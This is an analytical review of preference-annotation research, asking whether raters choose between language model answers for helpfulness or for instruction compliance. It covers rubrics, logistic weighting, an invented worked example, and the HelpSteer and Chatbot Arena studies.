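# Helpfulness or Instruction Compliance: What Drives Human Preference Between Language Model Answers

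## What "helpfulness", "compliance" and "main driver" mean in preference studies

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request, called the prompt. A model will usually answer the same prompt differently each time, and two models will differ more. Somebody can check the answer to a sum, but there is nothing to check a cover letter or a piece of advice against, so developers show a person the prompt with two answers and ask which is better, often allowing a tie. This judgement is called a pairwise comparison, and the person who makes it is called an annotator, or rater. Annotators may be paid contractors, volunteers, or users judging answers to their own questions. Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab*, describe side-by-side evaluation of this kind as widely adopted.

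Annotators may prefer an answer because it is more useful, meaning deeper, more specific or closer to what the user is trying to get done, or because it follows the prompt more exactly, including its length and format. Often one answer is better in both respects, so we can't tell from the choice which one mattered. Studies that try to separate the two reach different conclusions, and much of the disagreement comes from how they define their terms. "Helpfulness" in one study includes things that another counts as instruction following. "Main driver" also has two meanings, and the same data can make helpfulness the main driver under one and compliance the main driver under the other.

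### What developers do with the choices

Developers use pairwise comparisons to train models as well as to grade them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model built to follow instructions. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. They fitted it so that the difference between two answers' scores matches the log-odds that a contractor prefers one to the other. Then they tuned the language model to produce answers with high scores. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

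Whatever influences the annotators also influences the reward, so the language model learns to produce more of it. If annotators reward detail and ignore broken word limits, training will push the model towards detailed answers that break word limits. The reward model gives each answer a single number, which cannot show which quality earned it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) makes the related criticism that this kind of training treats all feedback alike, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a surface preference. It also calls the field's usual goal of "helpful, honest, and harmless" models underspecified.

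The other use is ranking models. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had 12 volunteers rank three models' answers to 80 prompts, with three volunteers per prompt. They used these rankings to compute how often each model beat each of the others, and to give each model an Elo score, as used in chess. Their own model beat Meta's Llama 2 Chat in 57.5% of the pairs and scored 1050 Elo points to its 979. Such a ranking shows which model people preferred, but not whether its answers were fuller or followed instructions more closely.

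### Helpfulness, and three layers of compliance

From here on, helpfulness means how well an answer serves the user's goal through its depth, specificity, correctness and relevance. Instruction compliance means how well an answer does what the prompt explicitly asks, including the task itself and any constraints. Constraints are explicit limits on form or content, such as a word count, a format or a banned word.

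Compliance can mean doing the right task, meeting the stated constraints, or serving a goal that the prompt never spells out, which is called goal-addressing. Suppose a prompt says, "Summarise this proposal for my manager in under 100 words." An answer that reviews the proposal does the wrong task. A 140-word summary does the right task but breaks a constraint. A 90-word summary that leaves out the price follows every stated instruction, but it isn't much use if the manager's job is to approve the spending. Goal-addressing overlaps with helpfulness, so someone who counts it as compliance will find that compliance explains a great deal of human preference.

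The InstructGPT contractors recorded the first two layers separately. For each answer, they marked whether it failed to follow the correct instruction or task, and whether it satisfied a constraint in the instruction, such as a limit of two paragraphs. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on both. No checkbox covered the unstated goal, but the definition of "helpful" that the contractors worked from includes "Answering the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it." The layers can conflict here, since an answer to the question the user meant may depart from the one they typed.

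*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes a system that does what its user instructs from one that does what its user intends, and notes a relatively clear consensus among technical researchers that nobody wants extreme literalism. A table in *Position* (2024), a paper on alignment between people and AI systems, lists these two targets alongside another, a system that does what the user's behaviour reveals they prefer. The table also gives the standard objections, including that people prefer some things that harm them. Pairwise comparisons are a form of revealed preference because they record behaviour, from which the researcher has to infer whether the annotator was enforcing the instruction or guessing at the intention.

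Annotators often have to guess what the user wanted, because they usually did not write the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues concede that a contractor could misread what the user intended. This makes it harder to judge whether an answer addresses the user's goal than to judge the other layers, since any careful reader can count words but only the user knows that the manager cares about the price. Some newer studies ask participants which answer they would prefer to receive themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) does this on a five-point scale.

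### Where real rubrics blur the line

Given these definitions, a researcher could in principle have annotators score helpfulness and compliance separately and see which score more closely matches their final choice, but current rubrics make this hard.

The ELOQUENT 2025 task, a public contest in predicting people's preferences, uses 1,242 comparisons of answers to 125 instructions. Fifteen native English speakers judged each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. For each criterion, they chose "A is better", "B is better", "Both are good" or "Both are bad" and explained their choice in writing. For relevance, Mikhailov and colleagues asked them "Which response better follows the prompt and completes the user's request?" The other questions were which answer was more human-like (naturalness), more truthful, less harmful (safety) and best overall. The annotators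 were told to judge each criterion independently of the others.

Relevance, on this wording, covers both following the prompt and completing the request. Suppose one answer keeps to a word limit but covers half the request, while another covers all of it but exceeds the limit. The first follows the prompt better and the second arguably completes the request better, so the annotator has to decide privately which matters more. There is also no criterion for depth or specificity, so an annotator impressed by a thorough answer can reflect that in the rating for relevance or for overall quality. If relevance closely tracked overall quality, the result could be read as evidence for either compliance or helpfulness as the main driver.

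Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tried to keep these aspects apart in *UltraFeedback*, a training dataset annotated by GPT-4 rather than a person. (A language model in this role is called an LLM judge.) GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Instruction following covered both the task goal and the restrictions, such as text styles, formats or designated methods. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer judge, GPT-5-mini, and a similar rubric in which the helpfulness score emphasises correctness and informativeness.

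In practice, each score also captures some of what the other is meant to measure. In Kim and colleagues' version of the helpfulness prompt, the judge first evaluates whether outputs "fulfill task objectives", and the middle score goes to an accurate answer with useful information "that meets the task's requirements". An answer that does the wrong task therefore loses marks for both helpfulness and instruction following. Instruction-following scores can also depend on detail the user never requested. In an example that Cui and colleagues print from their data, a user asks for the consensus on the best time to take vitamin D supplements, with no restrictions and no request for detail. Scoring instruction following alone, GPT-4 gave a short, direct answer 3 out of 5 because it lacked detail and skipped factors that might affect timing. It gave one of its own answers 4 on similar grounds, and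 gave two fuller answers 5. Cui and colleagues present these as accurate annotations, but by the definitions above they are helpfulness judgements labelled as compliance. An analyst who took the label at face value would attribute to compliance an effect that came from detail.

Guidelines for human annotators have the same problem. In HelpSteer, about 200 annotators in the United States rated single answers from 0 to 4 on five attributes. A correct answer there has no factual errors and "covers everything required in the instruction". An answer gets full marks for helpfulness when it fits the spirit of the prompt. One example in the guidelines asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light. An answer that only copies the passage's first sentence gets 0 for helpfulness and 1 for correctness. That answer is one sentence long and isn't a summary, so the 0 could be for either failure.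 Crowd workers in *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) used a definition of helpfulness that combined answering the question directly and correctly, staying on topic and giving useful information.

| Rubric | Doing the task | Meeting constraints | Depth and information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Yes/no field | Yes/no field | No field of its own |
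| Mikhailov and colleagues | Relevance | Relevance | No criterion of its own |
| Kim and colleagues | Instruction following, and again under helpfulness | Instruction following | Helpfulness |
| Wang and colleagues | Correctness and helpfulness | Correctness | Complexity and verbosity, partly correctness |

Some studies avoid this confusion by limiting what annotators may consider. *PADMÉ* (2026), a study of conversations with AI agents, asks annotators to judge one named criterion and ignore everything else. Its instructions state explicitly that a conversation can fail the task and still be the better one. This measures the criterion more cleanly, but it doesn't record an overall preference, meaning a single choice of the better answer, so it can't show how much the criterion affects that choice.

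### Reasons, weights and altered answers

Researchers have three ways of finding out what drives an overall preference, and each has a characteristic blind spot.

The simplest way to identify the main driver of a preference is to ask annotators for their reasons. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators compared long research reports under a fixed routine. They noted the information needs in the query, including its requested scope and output structure, read both reports in full, compared them on four dimensions, chose one, and wrote down the dominant reason. Stated reasons like these can reveal qualities that no researcher thought to measure, but they cannot establish what produced the choice, because annotators write them after choosing. A tally of stated reasons may overrepresent faults that are easy to name, since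 a broken word limit is easier to put into words than a sense that one answer has understood the problem. The routine can also bias the reasons toward compliance, because annotators have just listed the requested scope and structure. Recording only the dominant reason also leaves out whatever came second. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) proposes recording how annotators read, including estimates of where on the page they look, as evidence that does not depend on their own account. In one of its examples, attention is concentrated on an odd phrase about mayonnaise as a weapon, which shows that the phrase was noticed but not whether it helped or hurt.

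The statistical approach uses large amounts of ordinary preference data without changing the annotators' task. The researcher scores every answer on several qualities and calculates how well differences in those qualities predict the annotators' choices. Each quality gets a fitted weight, which measures how much a difference in it shifts the odds when the other measured qualities are equal. In HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues used an early, related method to predict the helpfulness ratings of single answers from four attributes. Correctness correlated with helpfulness at 0.85, coherence at 0.63, and complexity and verbosity at about 0.25 each; together the four accounted for 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness. Wang and colleagues take this to suggest that correctness and coherence have a significant influence on perceived helpfulness. That may be so, but their correctness score includes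 how fully an answer covers the instruction, so the 0.85 correlation cannot separate accuracy from compliance. Raters who like an answer may also mark it up on every attribute. In addition, a fitted weight reflects association, so some of a measured quality's weight may come from an unmeasured quality that tends to accompany it.

It is also worth checking whether the researchers set the weights in advance, because weights fitted to the resulting data would mostly reflect the researchers' own priorities. Kim and colleagues build their training pairs by averaging the judge's four scores and labelling the top answer as the preferred one, so each aspect has a weight of one quarter. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* gave crowd workers their weights as part of the task, and the sample instructions were to balance helpfulness and verbosity equally. Annotators in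 *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) scored quality by fluency, relevance to the instruction and substance, in that order of importance.

An experiment with altered answers comes closest to proving cause. The researcher changes one thing in an answer, such as inserting a banned word, and counts how many choices flip. If everything else is held fixed, the change must have caused the flips, but changing only one thing can be difficult. Cutting a 300-word answer to meet a 100-word limit also removes detail, so the researcher can't separate the effect of meeting the limit from the effect of losing detail. Researchers also can't use the experiment to estimate how often the difference arises in ordinary use, because they chose how many altered pairs to include.

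### The logistic model

Fitted weights for pairwise choices usually come from a logistic model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( Σₖ wₖ · [qₖ(A) − qₖ(B)] )

P is the probability that the annotator picks answer A over answer B. The letter k numbers the measured qualities, for instance k = 1 for meeting a constraint and k = 2 for detail. Answer A's score on quality k is qₖ(A), so the square bracket is the gap between the two answers on that quality, which is positive when A scores higher. The fitted weight for quality k is wₖ, and Σₖ adds up the weighted gaps over all the qualities. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), with e ≈ 2.718, turns the total into a probability. A total of 0 gives 50%, 0.62 gives 65% and 2.20 gives 90%.

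The total inside σ is the log-odds of A winning, which is the natural logarithm of its odds. If A wins 90% of the time, its odds are 90 to 10, or 9, and its log-odds are 2.20. Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds, so if the weight on constraints is 2.20, an answer that meets the constraint when the other breaks it has its odds of winning multiplied by nine.

Reward models like those Ouyang and colleagues trained use the same curve, but they replace the weighted sum of named qualities in the formula above with one learned score for the whole answer. They can therefore predict a choice without showing which qualities led to it.

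The formula makes the strong assumptions that extra detail is worth the same whether or not the answer has broken a constraint, and that the same weights apply to every annotator and prompt. The size of a weight also depends on its units, so a weight per extra word will look tiny beside a weight per broken constraint until someone decides how many extra words make a fair comparison with one broken constraint.

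### An invented example, and two senses of "main driver"

Suppose annotators compare 1,000 pairs of answers, in an example with invented numbers. In 100 pairs, the answers are equally detailed, but only one meets a constraint. In 800 pairs, one answer is more detailed, and both meet the constraint or both break it. In the remaining 100 pairs, the answers are equally detailed and equally compliant. Annotators prefer the compliant answer in 90 of the first 100 pairs and the more detailed answer in 520 of the 800.

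| Invented data | Pairs that differ | Wins | Win rate | Log-odds | Wins beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the constraint | 100 | 90 | 90% | 2.20 | 40 |
| More detail | 800 | 520 | 65% | 0.62 | 120 |

The last column shows wins minus the number expected by chance (50 in the first row and 400 in the second). Because no pair differs on both qualities, the log-odds are also the fitted weights.

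The main driver of these 1,000 choices depends on whether we measure strength or share. Compliance has the stronger effect. When the two answers differ on the constraint, annotators choose the compliant one nine times in ten, and no comparable gap in detail affects their choices nearly as much. But detail has the larger share, accounting for three times as many choices beyond chance as compliance does. Someone who reports only one of these measures can therefore make the data appear to favour either quality. Strength matters to a developer deciding whether to let a model ignore a word limit. Share is more useful for explaining why one model outranks another, because a ranking adds up all the pairs, including the many in which both answers complied.

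A factor's share depends on the models as much as on the people. Suppose the developers fix most of the constraint failures, so that only 20 pairs in 1,000 still differ on the constraint and the compliant answer wins 18 of them. Compliance now accounts for 8 choices beyond chance instead of 40, even though annotators care about it as much as before and its weight is still 2.20. If both answers always complied, compliance would account for no choices and nobody could estimate its weight. Weaker models or harder constraints have the opposite effect. With 400 pairs differing only on the constraint and 600 only on detail, the same win rates give compliance 160 choices beyond chance and detail 90.

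The ELOQUENT results may include a real case of a quality that no longer varies between answers. The best system in the contest predicted the annotators' safety judgements with 94% accuracy and their overall-quality judgements with 39%, although both had the same four options. Annotators probably gave nearly every pair the same safety verdict. That would make safety easy to predict but almost useless for explaining which answer they liked, and it would be weak evidence that they don't mind harmful answers.

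Estimates are also less precise when answers rarely differ. With 100 informative pairs in the invented example, the usual 95% interval for the compliance weight runs from about 1.5 to 2.9. With 20 pairs, it runs from about 0.7 to 3.7, which corresponds to a win rate between 68% and 97%. So a study can find no clear effect of compliance because its models usually complied, leaving few informative pairs.

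Some analysts rescale each weight by how much that quality varies across the dataset, which mixes the two senses. If a gap counts as one unit in either direction and the two answers appear in random order, rescaling changes the weights from 2.20 and 0.62 to about 0.69 and 0.55. Compliance still has the larger weight, but by a much smaller margin.

A study's method usually determines which sense it measures. Counting stated reasons tends to measure share. If every annotator in the example named the quality that favoured the winning answer, detail would get 520 mentions and the constraint 90. Altering answers measures strength, because the researcher makes every pair differ in the quality being tested. Fitted weights also measure strength, unless someone rescales them.

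None of the 1,000 invented pairs compares an answer that meets the constraint with a more detailed one that doesn't. For such a pair, the logistic model gives log-odds of 2.20 − 0.62 = 1.58, so the compliant answer should win about 83% of the time. That prediction holds only if the weights still add when the two qualities conflict, which could be tested by asking people to judge such pairs.

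## The reasons trained annotators give

The Nvidia team behind HelpSteer has since published two datasets in which annotators compared answers and wrote down why they preferred one. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) covers 9,125 pairs of answers, and the team believes it is the first open, general-purpose preference dataset with reasons written by people. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) covers 40,476 pairs, including some on science and computer code and some in 13 languages other than English. In both papers' counts of what the reasons mention, information and correctness come up far more often than tone. The counts don't show whether usefulness or compliance matters more, because words for both fall into the same categories.

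### Annotators and guidelines

For HelpSteer2-Preference, the data-labelling company Scale AI assigned three to five annotators to each pair of answers. They first rated each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Then they chose one answer as "slightly better", "better" or "much better" and gave a reason in a free-text box. They could reject both answers as invalid but couldn't rate them as equal.

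HelpSteer3-Preference kept this routine but used a larger, more specialised group of over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for the multilingual pairs. The annotators judged answers from 17 models and could use a search engine but not a language model.

The two sets of guidelines rank the criteria differently. In 2024, annotators had to put instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and favour the higher-ranked criterion in any trade-off. The guidelines defined instruction following broadly. If a user asked for a plan for a five-day surfing trip to Portugal, annotators had to check that the answer was an itinerary, covered five days in Portugal and included plenty of surfing. A missing table counted as an instruction-following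 failure if the user had asked for one, and as a formatting issue otherwise.

The 2025 guidelines made helpfulness the top priority, followed by correctness, with instruction following as its leading component, and then coherence. Length and complexity were normally supposed to affect the ranking only to break ties. But the guidelines define helpfulness as an overall quality rating that takes in all the other axes, and they require the ranking to agree with it. Annotators could call an answer "much better" only if it scored at least two points higher on helpfulness. An annotator who gave helpfulness as the reason for a preference was therefore saying little more than that the answer was better.

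Wang and colleagues found much the same thing in the 2024 data, where the strength of a preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the gap in helpfulness ratings. This correlation is too high for the annotators' helpfulness ratings to serve as a separate explanation of their choices.

### What filtering removed

For each HelpSteer2 pair, the researchers kept the three judgements closest to one another, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped the 10% of pairs in which even those three differed by more than two points. Agreement among the raw judgements was moderate, at 0.489 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it rose to 0.843 after this filtering. HelpSteer3-Preference reports 0.890 after similar steps, which also removed any pair that even one annotator had called invalid.

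For their analysis of the reasons in HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues randomly selected one justification per pair from an annotator whose verdict matched the average, which left 6,618. If two annotators preferred the fuller answer and a third preferred the one that kept to the word limit, the third annotator's reason could not be counted. The tallies therefore cover the reasons behind majority verdicts and leave out many of the cases in which people weighed helpfulness and compliance differently.

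### How often compliance could have decided

The 2024 guidelines told annotators to pick "slightly better" only when the two answers did not differ in instruction following or correctness. Compliance should therefore not have decided those choices, which puts a rough upper limit on the share it could have decided overall.

The averaged verdict was "slightly better" in 33.3% of pairs. In another 21.9% it rounded to zero, which the filtering rules allow only when annotators split between slight preferences in opposite directions. If annotators followed the rule for slight preferences, most of them saw no difference in compliance or correctness in about 55% of pairs, so compliance can have decided at most 45%. A one-point gap in helpfulness accompanied 58.0% of the slight preferences. If the rule was followed, then, annotators often found one answer more helpful even when both were equally compliant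 and correct.

The calculation depends on how strictly annotators followed the rule, and some of them probably used "slightly better" for a small breach of the instructions. It also estimates only the share of preferences that compliance accounts for. These data can't independently measure the strength of compliance, because the guidelines required "much better" whenever one answer followed all the instructions and the other did not.

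### What the reasons mention

Wang and colleagues sorted the HelpSteer2 justifications in two ways. They searched the text for keywords linked to each of the five attributes, chosen from the 500 most frequent words. They also had a language model, Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, judge, yes or no, whether each justification discussed each attribute. The 2025 paper uses only the keyword search, on both datasets.

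| Share of reasons mentioning | HelpSteer2, language model | HelpSteer2, keywords (2024 count) | HelpSteer2, keywords (2025 count) | HelpSteer3, keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 77.5% | 11.0% | 39.2% | 16.5% |
| Correctness | 61.4% | 12.9% | 67.7% | 49.4% |
| Coherence | 30.3% | 3.5% | 66.5% | 49.5% |
| Complexity | 8.0% | 0.6% | 17.1% | 9.2% |
| Verbosity | 23.6% | 4.0% | 46.5% | 31.2% |

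The language model also answered 24 more specific questions about each HelpSteer2 justification, based on factors from earlier research into what sways preference judgements. Wang and colleagues grouped these factors into those close to the HelpSteer attributes, those about style, and "sycophantic" ones, where an answer mirrors the user's writing style or agrees with their views.

| Group | Share of reasons | Most frequent factors in the group |
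|---|---|---|
| Close to the HelpSteer attributes | 90.1% | Informative 63.7%, well written 38.0%, relevant 36.7%, rigorous 22.3%, concise 19.7%, truthful 16.0% |
| Style | 5.9% | Engaging 2.7%, friendly 1.4%, entertaining 1.0%, persuasive 1.0% |
| Sycophantic | 1.4% | Matches the user's writing style 1.0%, agrees with stated views 0.3% |

A justification counts toward the 90.1% if it mentions any one of eleven broad qualities, so the individual figures are more useful. Annotators mentioned "informative", the closest of the 24 factors to depth, in almost two thirds of their reasons. They mentioned "relevant", perhaps the closest to doing the task, in just over a third. Although 61.4% of the reasons discussed "correctness or completeness", only 16.0% mentioned truthfulness, so many of the 61.4% probably concerned how much an answer covered.

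This evidence leans towards helpfulness, even though the annotators were told to put instruction following first. But the language model was never asked whether a justification mentioned an instruction or a constraint. If an annotator complained that an answer exceeded its word limit, the model could only record that as a comment on conciseness, relevance or something similar.

### Problems with the keyword counts

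The keywords spread helpfulness and instruction compliance across all five attributes. "Instruction" is on the helpfulness list, next to "useful". "Misses" and "incomplete" count as correctness, "format" and "list" as coherence, and "long" and "length" as verbosity. An invented justification such as "Response 2 misses the requested format and is too long" contains only complaints about broken constraints, yet it would count towards correctness, coherence and verbosity.

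Words for depth are also spread across categories. "Informative" counts as correctness, "detailed" and "thorough" as verbosity, and "depth" itself as complexity. A high figure for correctness could therefore come from annotators who care about facts, constraints, detail or any mix of these. The lists also count mentions that didn't affect the annotator's choice, so "both responses are accurate" counts towards correctness even though it describes a tie.

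The HelpSteer2 figures also changed greatly between the two papers. The keyword lists are the same, but the share for coherence went from 3.5% to 66.5%, and the shares for the other attributes rose at least threefold. In 2024 the researchers remarked that verbosity had overtaken coherence, but in the recount coherence is well ahead. The average length given with the new count matches that of the full set of justifications, not the 6,618 used in 2024. A different sample can't explain the rise, though, because the 6,618 were slightly longer on average. Wang and colleagues don't mention the change when they report the new figures.

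They describe keyword matching as precise but likely to miss a lot, so its figures should be lower than the language model's. In the recount, however, keyword matching found more mentions than the model did for every attribute except helpfulness. Either the model missed more than half the comments on coherence, or common words such as "clear", "directly" and "list" often appear in sentences about something else.

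Differences in length also complicate comparisons between the datasets. Annotators in 2025 had to keep their reasons to one or two sentences, and the average length fell from 483 characters to 215. Wang and colleagues say HelpSteer2 scores higher on every attribute because its longer reasons contain more keywords.

As a rough estimate, if keywords were spread evenly through the HelpSteer2 justifications, cutting the justifications to 215 characters would lower the shares to about 20% for helpfulness, 40% for correctness, 38% for coherence, 8% for complexity and 24% for verbosity. The actual HelpSteer3 shares are higher for every attribute except helpfulness, which is lower at 16.5%. So helpfulness words did not become more common when helpfulness became the top criterion. Perhaps annotators saw little point in writing "more helpful" when the ranking already implied it, especially as the guidelines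 warned them against vague statements.

The kinds of task within HelpSteer3-Preference differ as well:

| HelpSteer3 reasons, by keyword | General | Science | Code | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 17.2% | 17.7% | 19.6% | 10.5% |
| Correctness | 49.4% | 62.4% | 55.1% | 41.9% |
| Coherence | 50.0% | 56.5% | 54.0% | 39.1% |
| Complexity | 8.6% | 10.7% | 12.5% | 6.0% |
| Verbosity | 31.3% | 33.5% | 38.0% | 21.7% |
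| Average length (characters) | 228 | 223 | 247 | 144 |

Science annotators wrote about correctness more than general annotators did, and their justifications were almost the same length, so the difference is probably real. The multilingual figures are low mostly because the justifications were short. For code, Wang and colleagues attribute the extra mentions of verbosity to a line added to the guidelines, which asked annotators to check whether the code had enough explanatory comments.

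### Why style hardly appears

Annotators often cite how an answer is written, with "well written" at 38.0% and "structured" at 13.5%. Both reasons belong to the group close to the HelpSteer attributes, so they don't count towards the 5.9% for the style group, which covers qualities of manner such as friendliness, politeness and humour.

Wang and colleagues note that stylistic and sycophantic factors substantially influenced human judgements in earlier work. They take their own low shares, even for tone, as a sign that their guidance to focus on "substance" worked, rather than as evidence about people in general.

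Even on their reading, the guidance may have changed the choices or only the explanations. An annotator might prefer the warmer answer, then check the list of approved criteria and find that it is also a little clearer. The 2025 guidelines also told annotators to avoid first-person statements such as "I think that...", which discourages them from reporting a personal liking. Some HelpSteer2 reasons seem written to fit the rating form. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) prints one organized under the labels "Helpfulness" and "Clarity".

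Bell and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people seldom mention a quality both answers already have. They compared the HelpSteer2 reasons with statements from the PRISM survey, in which people described how AI systems should behave in general. Words about tone appeared in 3.6% of the HelpSteer2 records and 25.5% of the PRISM records, and words about safety appeared in 2.5% and 10.7%. Words about directness were more common in HelpSteer2, at 14.2% compared with 8.3% in PRISM.

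This fits the idea that annotators have little to say about politeness or harm when the models are polite and harmless. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the PRISM respondents answered a different question, without two answers or Nvidia's guidelines in front of them. Both explanations probably account for some of the gap, but nobody has tested the same annotators on the same pairs without the guidelines.

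### Whether stated reasons explain the choices

An annotator's written reason can correct a wrong guess about why they chose an answer. In a HelpSteer2 example that Bell and colleagues discuss, a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One answer is a short request to restate the message in English. The other is longer, with a list of the unfamiliar words and a request for context. The annotator explained that they preferred the longer answer because the short one seemed snarky and dismissive. Without that explanation, an analyst might have assumed the reason was the longer answer's detail.

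Bell and colleagues also had a language model infer principles from the choices in HelpSteer2 without seeing the annotators' reasons. Five of the ten principles it produced were about giving comprehensive, elaborated or detailed answers, and one was about answering the user's specific request directly. The flurk example suggests that some of this apparent preference for detail could be a preference for something that often accompanies it.

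All this assumes that the reasons annotators write down are their real ones. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment on "choice blindness", in which researchers secretly swap a person's choice for the option they rejected and see whether the person notices. The experiment involved 50 people recruited online and 200 swaps between language model answers. Some participants who missed the swap gave reasons that drew on the answer they had rejected, so people can evidently give a plausible reason for a choice they didn't make. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, or only vague praise.

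Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly, in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, that annotators often construct a preference on the spot from cues in the task. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from the data flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. People disagree more about harm than about whether an answer is complete, so the figure may not apply to judgments of completeness. HelpSteer annotators also had more to base their reasons on than the people in the swap experiment, because they had just rated both answers on five attributes. Those ratings make an invented reason less likely, but they also give annotators terms they could use to invent one.

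If the annotators' reasons held much information about what makes an answer better, training a reward model on them would probably help. Wang and colleagues trained one model to write a justification before naming the better answer, and it scored 88.1 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. A version trained only to name the better answer scored 90.0. This is weak evidence that the reasons hold little information, because RewardBench doesn't test these annotators' choices, and a model that has to write out an argument has more chances to make a mistake.

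Another check is to record how people read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, 300 people recruited online chose the more helpful answer in 1,000 pairs, with three people judging each pair. The researchers blurred the text except where a person pointed the mouse, which showed what each person read and in what order.

Participants re-read something in 54% of trials. They re-read the answer they went on to choose in 38.4% of cases, the rejected answer in 25.4% and the prompt in 26.1%. Of those who re-read anything, 74.0% finished on the answer they chose, which the researchers interpret as a last check before submitting. Participants also skipped more words in the rejected answer than in the chosen one, mostly towards the end, which suggests that many made up their minds partway through.

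Reading like this would make some breaches of an instruction easy to miss. A person has to remember or reread the prompt, and read the answer to the end, to notice that it omits the fourth of five requested items or breaks a rule about its last sentence. A general impression of depth forms much sooner. The study can't show whether this affected anyone's choice, because participants picked their reason from a menu of "More Helpful", "More Accurate", "More Concise", "Less Harmful" and "Other", with no option for following the instructions. They were also crowd workers with a short tutorial, and their agreement was only 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. HelpSteer annotators had to consult detailed guidelines and rate every answer before choosing, so they probably read more of each one.

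None of these studies sorts free-text reasons into separate categories for compliance and usefulness, but Nvidia has released both datasets openly, so a researcher could. The HelpSteer3 rating form already has one checkbox for missing key information and another for missing a specific requirement of the prompt. Sorting the justifications the same way would show which complaint is more common when an answer loses a comparison.

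## Qualities and faults that predict crowd judgements

Annotators' written reasons leave out anything they didn't notice or didn't think worth mentioning. Weights fitted to their judgements avoid this problem because they rely on labels attached to the answers rather than the annotators' explanations. Three studies fitted such weights, mostly to the judgements of people who applied their own standards. In all three, people generally marked down answers that failed to engage with the request. Only one study measured constraints well enough to compare them with length and detail. In that study, when a request contained constraints, meeting them was the best predictor of people's judgements.

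### Constraints against length and detail

*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people type a request, see answers from two models and pick the better one. Because the voters wrote the requests themselves, they knew what they wanted. The researchers dropped ties and conversations with more than one turn, then sampled 5,240 pairs so that every type of request was well represented.

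The researchers defined 29 properties. Most apply to any answer, such as length, clarity, friendliness and rich information. Five apply only to some requests, including meeting explicit constraints and supporting the user's stated opinions. The last three count minor, moderate and severe errors. The researchers measured length by counting words and had GPT-4-Turbo label everything else. GPT-4-Turbo listed each explicit constraint in the request and scored both answers on each from 0 to 3, and the researchers averaged the scores. GPT-4-Turbo found at least one constraint in 1,418 requests, or 27%.

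For each pair and property, the researchers recorded +1 if answer A was ahead, −1 if B was ahead and 0 if they were level. They then fitted the logistic model described earlier to each type of request separately, using these values as the gaps between the answers. Applying σ to a property's fitted weight gives the probability that an answer wins when it is ahead on that property and level on the other 28. Overall, the model's predictions matched 78% of people's votes.

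| Type of request | Strongest property | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Rich information | Length | Good formatting |
| Chat and value judgements | Length | Friendliness | No severe errors |
| Knowledge questions | No severe errors | Length | Relevance |
| Code | Novelty | Rich information | Length |
| Exam questions | No severe errors | Step-by-step solution | Authoritative tone |
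| Creative writing | Novelty | No severe errors | Meets constraints |
| Functional writing, such as emails | Meets constraints | Authoritative tone | Rich information |
| Daily tasks, such as planning | Meets constraints | Novelty | No severe errors |
| Text processing, such as summaries | No severe errors | Meets constraints | Relevance |
| Unsafe requests | No severe errors | Relevance | Meets constraints |
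| Other | Novelty | No severe errors | Relevance |
| Any request with explicit constraints | Meets constraints | Relevance | No severe errors |
| Any request that states an opinion | Supports the opinion | Rich information | Good formatting |
| Any request with unclear intent | Relevance | Clarifies the intent | No severe errors |

Length or rich information is in the top three for five of the eleven types of request. Meeting constraints is also in the top three for five types, and only functional writing is in both groups. This split probably reflects how often people state constraints. People usually say something about form when they ask for an email, but usually not when they ask for advice on a stained carpet. When Li and colleagues pooled the 1,418 requests that did contain constraints, meeting them ranked first, and neither length nor rich information was in the top three.

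The regression also puts constraints at a disadvantage. It is Bayesian, with a prior that every weight is close to zero, and it takes evidence to move a weight away from zero. A property on which answers rarely differ provides little evidence. I calculate roughly that a property that wins 70% of the time would be estimated at about 68% if the answers differed on it in 400 pairs, but at about 54% if they differed in only 40. Answers can differ on constraints only if the request has some, whereas they can differ in length on any request. This makes it more impressive that constraints came first for daily tasks and functional writing. It also means that the advice results don't show that people seeking advice ignore constraints.

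The ranking could also change with different thresholds for counting one answer as ahead. Any gap in the average constraint score was enough for a +1. Length counted only if the shorter answer had fewer than 70% as many words as the longer one, and relevance counted only if exactly one answer was entirely irrelevant.

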